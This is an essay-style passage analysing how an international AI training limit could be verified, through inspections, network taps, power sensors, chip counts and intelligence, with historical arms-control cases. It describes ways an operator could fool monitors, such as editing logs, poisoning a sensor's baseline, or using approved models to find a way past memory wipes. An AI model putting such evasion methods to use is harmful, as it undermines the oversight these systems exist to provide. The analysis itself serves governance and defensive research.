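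Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In Downs and colleagues' model of two countries with 100% tariffs, a threat to retaliate for two periods can protect a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. The punishment has to take away at least as much as the state gained by cheating, whether or not that is proportionate to the harm.

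The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mostly persuasive. The SALT II agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union each increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, so neither had much reason to break it. In trade, by contrast, governments made retaliation much easier to authorise when they created the World Trade Organization and agreed to deeper commitments. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they required large cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked. That explanation is weaker for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

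For AI, each side of this dispute seems right about different rules. The incident channel between China and the United States requires little of either government, and it is most likely to fail for the reasons Chayes and Chayes emphasise: its terms are vague, and a government may not know what its own companies have done. A strict cap on training is a deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, because states would have to give up something they are spending heavily to get. Tolerating a few violations of a cap would also be riskier than in most environmental treaties, because one successful secret training run might change the military balance, while one country's excess under those treaties adds a little to a shared problem.

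The history of oil pollution suggests how to make a demanding rule easier to keep. For more than two decades, governments tried with little success to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and owners complied almost perfectly even though the tanks were expensive. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues use the case to show that transparency worked because violators could be penalised. The case also supports rules about chips and data centres over rules about what developers do with them, as long as developers can't meet the equipment limits and still do the dangerous work.

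### Checks that reveal too much

Two governments could both want a limit on AI training, and intend to keep it, and still fail to agree on inspections. Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is rare when arming is so expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money, and could rule out secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere.

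Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. These requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness, and if the minimum is above the maximum, no deal will work. Without the security problem, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating is, because the states can increase openness until cheating is hopeless.

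Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn, but senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, a misunderstanding that contributed to the 2003 war.

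Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. Shipyards took years to build a battleship in plain view, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly between civilian and military work, and Britain refused inspections that would have exposed how low its military stocks were. Coe and Vaynman count the naval limits as the period's main success, but Downs and colleagues point out that several countries exceeded them, including Japan, which built a cruiser 20% larger than announced. Outsiders could count ships much more reliably than they could judge their tonnage. Similarly, they might be able to count data centres from satellites without knowing how much AI training goes on inside.

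Whether AI is more like battleships or aircraft depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is built into a country's economy and armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies both features. Katzke and Futerman concede that, in general, AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply built in. But they are hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which would need the very largest data centres and which nothing else yet depends on. States could also keep training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors at one would learn little about the other.

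This is too optimistic for the limits that governments might actually discuss. The chips that train a model can also run it, and companies sell each new frontier model to ordinary customers, so there is no obvious point at which commercial development becomes a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman note that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute.

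Inspection of AI laboratories could also leak knowledge that helps the inspectors' own country catch up without any attack, a risk that most weapons inspections don't create. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question them, and have physical access to hardware and research projects. Such inspectors would probably notice a large unauthorised run, but they might also learn how to train a better model and take that knowledge home. The United States, as the leader, has more to lose from such a leak. Coe and Vaynman argue that closed states face the harsher trade-off because less about them is already public. If they are right, China has more to lose from inspection in general.

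The 1987 missile treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes get around the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reported whether a cluster had exceeded the training cap without revealing anything about the model. Each government would have to be convinced that the device couldn't be fooled and that the other side hadn't built anything else into it.

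## Checking declared data centres and laboratories

Inspection starts with a declaration, in which a state lists its large data centres and AI laboratories and opens them to checks. Even a sealed device that reported only whether a cluster had stayed under a cap would have to be installed in a known building, and someone from each side would have to confirm the wiring. Hidden sites need other methods.

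### A visit to a declared site

No state has hosted an inspection of this kind under a treaty, so the steps come from proposals. One of the most detailed is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft. It assumes the hardest case, in which each government cooperates closely with its own companies, the inspected side wants to cheat, and the inspecting side wants to steal secrets.

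The operator first declares how many chips of each type the site holds, how cables connect them, and which models they run. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisory board, lists the amount of compute, its location, and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders can check now or soon. Inspectors would count the chips and compare the total with the makers' sales records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, points out in its *Summary* (2026) that the count doesn't show whether the chips are training models or running them, so an operator who claims to be only serving customers has to prove it.

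The proof depends on network taps, small devices that copy the data passing along the cables between servers. Each tap turns the data into a short string called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, so it can't read the data. The operator stores the originals, and if it later changes them, they will no longer match the hashes. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests keeping the taps simple enough to inspect physically and letting the operator monitor everything they send out.

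Guards, cameras and sensors protect the taps and record who enters, what equipment visitors touch, and whether the servers give off radio signals or sounds that could carry data out. Inspectors open a random sample of the equipment from time to time. Neither side trusts a chip that the other made, even after inspecting it.

*If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the audit that follows. The inspecting state sends thousands of requests a day, each identifying one output by its hash. The operator feeds the original data into a secure set of computers inside the data centre. These computers check that the data match the hash, rerun the calculation with the declared model, and release a result in a format both sides agreed beforehand, such as pass or fail.

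Checking a small random sample of a data centre's recorded work can be enough to detect cheating, because a useful violation would take up a large share of the computing. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s wants to secretly complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year. The whole cluster could do it in 29 days, so spreading it over the year would take about 8% of the cluster's capacity. If 8% of the recorded work were false, 100 random checks would miss all of it about one time in 4,000. If only 0.01% were false, 3,000 checks would miss it about three times in four, but that share equals the output of ten chips, which would need about 800 years to complete the run.

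However, sampling only tests work that the taps recorded. A cheater could answer every request honestly and train on chips that the taps missed. Inspectors therefore also have to compare the total of the declared jobs with what the chips could have done, using power meters or other sensors for an independent estimate.

### When the records do not match

A discrepancy would be a gap in the stream of hashes, stored data that no longer match their hash, a rerun that gives a different output, an unapproved model, or computing that the declared jobs can't explain. Any of these can have an innocent cause. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. If one check in 10,000 failed for such reasons, 3,000 checks a day at a single site would produce about two false alerts a week.

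Inspectors need a way to tell malfunctions from violations, because the checks deter nobody if operators can blame every alert on a fault, and the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every alert as a violation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the equipment in advance to learn its usual faults, then agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive follow-up checks that must end in a finding of error or malice. Agreeing on this procedure may be harder than agreeing on the hardware. China and the United States have not even published a definition of an incident for their alert channel.

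### Six layers of checking

The standard overview of the field is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and considers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. The paper divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared computing is what the state claims and that there is no undeclared computing. For both, it proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

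| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs its own activity | Some versions are common; treaty use needs research | Each state must trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy and check data passing between chips | Needs research; can fit some existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and trusted computers rerun part of it | Needs research; can fit existing chips | Code or data designed to fool the rerun |
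| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Nearly ready | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

States could use the three human layers with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the technical layers until research advances substantially.

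Whistleblower programmes and interviews also both depend on employees who are willing to talk, so they are less independent of each other than of the machines. If a secret project needs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 18%. A government that picks its staff carefully and punishes informers can make both methods less likely to expose a project.

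The chip layer looks the most mature because companies already sell "confidential computing", features that encrypt data while the chip processes it and certify what software the chip has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that these features require trust in the manufacturer, offer limited protection against physical attack, and are usually impractical for the largest models. Under a treaty, China would have to trust the security features of American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust those in Chinese substitutes.

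Analog sensors have improved more than the table suggests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to measure the current flowing into an AI chip, recording 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A program trained only on permitted work then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that the operator had disguised in five ways. When prohibited training alternated with declared inference, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

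The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster produced alarms that often, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips or ignore brief alarms. A more serious weakness is that the monitor learns what is normal from a recording of honest work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. Inspectors would have to control the recording as closely as the sensors.

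### Inspectors inside the laboratory

People disagree about which of these tools a treaty needs, partly because they want to enforce different rules. AI Frontiers argues that governments don't have to wait for new technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Much of the monitoring already exists, because most AI companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for anything suspicious.

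Inspecting declared sites is the only one of the three main designs that could police detailed rules about research. Inspectors could check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much compute a company gives to its own models for internal use, and which skills the later stages of training are meant to improve. They could look first at the largest computing jobs and ask what each was for.

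The equipment would be cheap, but qualified inspectors would be expensive. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million, and those companies would want to hire good inspectors. Whole-lab inspection is also by far the most intrusive design, since a foreign government would see unfinished research, security weaknesses and staff conversations.

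Inspectors would rely heavily on monitoring systems that the company runs, which is the weak point of this approach. Those systems are effective against a rogue team inside the company, but if the company and its government cheat together, they can edit the logs before the inspectors see them or move the sensitive work to an undeclared laboratory. Physical access and unannounced questions would make this harder, but AI Frontiers overstates the strength of low-tech checks when it describes them as robust on their own.

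### Machines that run only approved models

Inference-only verification confirms that a data centre is running permitted models and not training any. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in this approach among verification researchers. The approach would suit a pause on training, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

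The method relies on training producing new weights that must be stored somewhere, while inference reuses the old ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the machines' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained version before the operator could copy it in full to the servers that run models. Inspectors would also recompute outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity for smuggled training data. According to the essay, either measure would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and developers would need at least a year to find a way round them, though that figure is a guess.

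That guess assumes no rapid AI-driven research in the meantime, but approved models could do some of that research. An inference-only rule lets a company run thousands of copies of its best model. Unless inspectors also check what the copies are working on, the company could use them during the pause to design the next model or look for a way past the wipes. *A system overview* treats the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch.

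This design protects secrets well because weights and customers' data never leave the site in readable form. Its cost is less certain because nobody has built the system at full scale. The target in the same draft is to keep monitoring equipment below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $10 billion data centre, those limits would be about $1 billion and $100 million. Companies would also be unable to train any models at the site, even to make them safer.

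Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed audit computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computing than the inference they checked, but researchers have narrowed the gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on AI development. They would still leave the accounting problem open, because proving that one chip ran the approved model doesn't show what other chips ran.

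### Training within a limit

Some advocates would rather let training continue up to a cap. Lui considers this more technically demanding but warns against relying mostly on inference-only checks, since a cap would allow some training to continue. Lui also discusses AI 2040, a slowdown plan that recommends inference-only checks at first and verified training later.

A training run saves copies of the model at intervals. An inspector can pick two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the second copy. This takes far more computing than checking a single answer. Rerunning just 0.1% of the 29-day run would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for nearly three days. Even if the result matches, the operator might have designed the code or data to pass a partial rerun while concealing something else. Baker and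 colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

Training across several sites creates more traffic to explain. One proposal, from a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is to treat each cluster separately and require an explanation for all data entering or leaving it. Inspectors would sample the fibre links at random, so the operator would never know which one they were watching.

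*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much compute a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of capping the compute used in each run. The company would log every job with its user, chips, running time, model and data. Every two weeks it would publish the share of its compute that went to each kind of work, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those it had classed as having little effect on capabilities. An outside auditor would check the figures. In one of the paper's examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

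The classification is the weak point. Better data-filtering software might make a model both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure would be tempted to call work on it safety work. The company could also move research to computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen say their basic method couldn't withstand this pressure, but extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26-operation run in about seven weeks. That margin would be acceptable if the aim were to slow a company's research, but it would not prevent a single forbidden run.

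Limited training falls between the other two designs in intrusiveness. The audit computers would need the training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, but with enough automation no foreign inspector would have to read them.

### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so the test is more informative than a company's own demonstration.

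Much work remains before the tap design can scale from a rack to a data centre. The documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software version of the design, reports that Amodo rated only four of the 17 engineering projects it needs as active. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, summarises the state of the tools in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He sensibly concludes that if governments agreed on a training pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on, so they would do more to reduce the cost of an agreement than to make one possible.

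On 24 November, American, British and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods as complementary. It also considers how the United States and China could do research on verification that both would trust, which matters because it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a tap designed only by Americans. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of governments and industry.

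### What older inspections suggest

Rivals have accepted close inspection before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. An international body in The Hague runs chemical weapons inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

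In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University dataset of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. A deal between the United States and China would therefore probably begin with the two countries' own inspectors, and an international inspectorate would become more useful as other countries joined.

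These figures show what governments chose, which may not be what worked. Many of the two-party treaties were also successive agreements between Washington and Moscow, so they are hardly independent cases.

The case for continuous monitoring is stronger than the percentages, because it rests on the speed of AI. The atomic agency averages a little over two activities per facility per year, and a large training run can begin and end between them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring of computing, with visits to investigate anomalies. They would let an anomaly trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. That would solve this problem, but if alarms were as frequent as Kimpson's, it could also send inspectors out every day for nothing.

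They also point out that the comparison with weapons fails in two ways. Chemical inspectors look for a banned substance, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. They would also have to revise their procedures every year or two, while the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

### Would China and American companies let inspectors in?

Chatham House, a London think tank, says China "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. If so, whole-lab inspections and any training checks in which foreigners read the code are impossible in China. Chatham House gives no reasons for this claim. It fits Beijing's general secrecy, but it describes a negotiating position that no American government has tested by offering equal access.

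Hashes and sealed audits are one way to address the objection, because the inspecting state would see neither the weights nor the training process. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that software can inspect more discreetly than a person, because people remember what they see, whereas both sides can check a program line by line to confirm that it will disclose only the agreed result. OpenMined, a non-profit, tested the idea with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in a demonstration that let the parties inspect each other's code. The three organisations are on friendly terms with one another, however. China would also have to believe that the hardware running the code contained no back door, which is why *A system overview* has each side rely only on chips it made itself.

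Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also describes privacy-preserving computation as promising, but predicts severe political difficulty with detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. The same difficulty would probably arise at military data centres.

AI Frontiers argues instead that each country would lose secrets but learn the other's, and that rival governments can already steal much of what AI companies know by hacking them or recruiting their employees. This is only partly convincing, because theft is slow and incomplete and a company can improve its defences, while an inspector with lawful access to everything would keep seeing new work as it appeared. Because China is behind, it might still find the exchange more attractive than Chatham House expects, at least for commercial secrets. Several leading Chinese developers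 already publish their models' weights, so for those models the training process is the main thing left to protect.

The United States might be the first to refuse inspections. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement, and that companies resist verification because the market rewards secrecy and speed. Some executives have since become more open to outside scrutiny. McKay (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that Amodei asked AI companies in September 2026 to admit embedded outside evaluators. But a company that would welcome evaluators of its own choosing could still object strongly to Chinese government inspectors reading its code and messages.

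The Hercules plant in Utah shows that an American company can host a rival power's inspectors for years. But those inspectors monitored what left the site, and Hercules had little room to refuse them because it was making missiles for the US government. AI companies have millions of private customers and much more freedom to lobby against a treaty. They would probably accept taps that send out only hashes more readily than inspection of a whole lab, because such taps are closer to what Hercules accepted. They would still want to know who would be liable if a Chinese-made tap brought down a customer's service.

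## Finding undeclared computing power

Inspectors, network taps and power sensors can show that a declared data centre is keeping to its limits, but they reveal nothing about an undeclared one. Other states have to find a covert programme by noticing what it needs: a site with power and cooling, a large number of chips, and people who know about it. How much they can notice depends mostly on how much computing the programme does and how quickly.

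### How big a hidden site would be

The same run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s, each delivering about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, so the site needs roughly 14 megawatts.

This is an ordinary industrial load. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, comparable to the use of 5,500 American homes. China uses, on average, roughly 80,000 times as much electricity as the 14-megawatt site.

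A state that wanted to finish the run sooner would be easier to catch, because its site would need more power. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days, but the site needs about 140 megawatts and a newly built substation and power lines. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario about a negotiated slowdown, includes a branch with a covert Chinese project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those would need 700 megawatts, about as much as a large coal-fired generating unit produces.

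This calculation covers only one training run. A real programme would also need chips for many smaller experiments beforehand and for using the model afterwards, so it would probably be larger or slower than calculated here.

### Satellite images and electricity

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as ways to detect a violation without the suspected state's permission.

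Analysts can look in satellite images for new buildings with transformers, backup generators and rows of large cooling fans. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can draw. The research group Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of very large AI data centres this way. Construction also takes many months, which gives analysts several chances to notice a new site before anyone trains a model there.

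The images don't show what kind of chips a building contains or what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Those figures date from 2023 and 2024, and there are more large sites now. If analysts correctly ruled out 95% of 500 data centres that broke no rules, they would still have 25 false leads. They would also learn much less about equipment in older industrial buildings or underground.

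Electricity records could narrow the search. Unlike an office or a shopping centre, a training cluster draws a high, fairly steady load day and night, but so do many factories. The records also belong to the grid operator, which in China is a state company. Other countries would see them only if the treaty required it, and would then have to trust that they were accurate. Energy monitoring is therefore useful mainly for sites of 100 megawatts or more, which are few enough to check one by one.

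Nuclear tests are much easier to monitor from a distance than AI training runs, which have no comparably distinctive signature. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a network of about 300 stations detects the acoustic waves and collects the airborne particles that nuclear tests produce.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, whereas most data centres contain none, so a search for buildings would waste much of its effort. Auditors would start from each manufacturer's production and sales records, locate every chip, and investigate any that were missing. These audits could expose a covert programme before it trained anything. They would miss chips that dropped out of the records before the treaty began, and foreign manufacturers'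 records don't include the chips that China makes for itself.

The count would also have to be extremely accurate. In *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If auditors located 99% of them, 2 million would still be missing, which is 200 times as many as the 290-day run needs. To get the number missing below 10,000, they would have to locate more than 99.995%. Most of the missing chips would probably be broken, scrapped or wrongly recorded, but the auditors couldn't prove it.

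The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that a covert programme would progress very slowly because it would have so little of the world's computing power. Its hypothetical Chinese project has 0.25% of the total. This is reassuring if the aim is to stop a hidden project from overtaking everyone else, but less so if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses a much stricter rule, under which owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, far too little to detect by satellite or from electricity records. The proposal relies on locating and tracking nearly all existing chips at the start, on whistleblowers, and on challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand to visit a suspicious site.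 MIRI argues that a hidden network of such small clusters would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and concludes that it would be highly unlikely to stay secret. This conclusion depends heavily on the initial count, because a state that kept 100,000 chips out of the count could house them in far fewer places if nobody was looking for them.

Chips could also help show where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would prove that the chip was not in China. The method reveals only a general location and needs no site visit, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it fails if anyone extracts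 the key. Current chips probably aren't secure enough against a determined state.

### What smuggling into China shows

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many H100s could finish the 10^26-operation run in three weeks. The wide range means that even well-informed outsiders didn't know the number to within a factor of ten.

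Prosecutors have caught some of the sellers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, that is about 4,000 chips, or 3% of the median estimate for 2024.

A larger case came to light in October 2026. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), American officials suspected that an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was steering Nvidia chips to China, and concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* values the chips the company is accused of smuggling at $2 billion, which would be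 roughly 50,000 chips at the same price. In late November, Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang Found Using Nvidia's Powerful AI* (2026) passed on a report that a Chinese data centre linked to the same executive was using advanced Nvidia chips.

Researchers have also found evidence in the models themselves. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined published weights from four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Training starts from random numbers, which different generations of chips generate slightly differently. The researchers recovered traces of these numbers from the weights and looked for hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips whose export the United States restricts. Earlier models from the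 same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The researchers confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six models.

This is good evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips, but it doesn't prove that they did all the training on them. It also doesn't show where the chips were, since Chinese companies have rented chips in overseas data centres. The technique only works on models whose weights outsiders can get, so it would be of little use against a covert programme that published nothing.

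US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia has since built location software, which Reuters reported in December 2025 would be optional for customers. Buyers who want to hide their chips are the least likely to use a voluntary check. Even a mandatory check would do little about chips already sold, unless their owners agreed to install an update.

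A treaty should do better than export controls, because China would have agreed to the count and inspectors could look for chips inside the country. But the Chinese state may be part of the smuggling. Ilie (2026) reports in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* that China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. If so, an honest declaration would require Beijing to reveal chips that its own agents had hidden. Negotiators could make that easier by promising not to punish anyone for chips that China declared at the start.

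The Megaspeed case also suggests that the United States was better at gathering intelligence than at acting on it. According to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot*, officials briefed Trump on the findings, but he chose not to act, partly because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade with China.

### Spies, informers and the Soviet precedent

Intelligence agencies can learn things that satellites and sales records don't show, such as who ordered a project and what it is for. One intercepted message could identify the right building among hundreds. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, making human sources with direct knowledge more valuable. But such sources are hard to recruit in a closed state, and agencies can also wrongly conclude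 that a programme exists, as they did with Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence against relying on them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. The convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

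The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme, which developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

Western governments had suspicions, and American satellites photographed some of the sites, but from above a weapons plant looked much like a pharmaceutical one. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues were not able to visit the city and interview families until 1992. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind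 of the laboratory on a single day.

The decisive information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty.

A huge Soviet violation lasted more than 15 years before a senior insider exposed it. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average, one such defector in 15 years is about two per million people per year. At that rate, a hidden AI project with 2,000 staff would have only about a 1% chance of losing a comparable insider within three years. This estimate is very crude and probably too pessimistic, because most Soviet employees knew only their own part of the work, could not travel freely, and had nobody safe to tell. A treaty that offered informers protection and money should do better, as long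 as the state could not stop them from leaving.

An AI programme would also need more distinctive equipment. The Soviet Union could make its own fermenters for growing bacteria, and it needed similar ones for vaccines. A covert AI programme, by contrast, needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to how well a state can keep its staff quiet than to how well it can hide its hardware.

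Nuclear inspections have a much better record than the Biological Weapons Convention. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems, which detected the few serious attempts at cheating. Some of their weaker predecessors missed major violations. This record would not include violations that nobody discovered, but the contrast with the Convention is large enough to suggest that access on the ground matters a great deal.

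### The computing needed keeps falling

Until recently, 10^26 operations seemed a modest amount for a frontier model. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He also says that public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the computing used for some of the best-known commercial models, they will struggle to estimate how much a secret one needs.

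The disclosure alarmed some supporters of a treaty. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called it really bad news for most agreements that rely on checking compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" means Anthropic's largest models may have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. The 10,000-chip site would need nearly two and a half years to reach that. But Vladimir_Nesov also estimated that methods introduced in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of about three, back to about 10^26.

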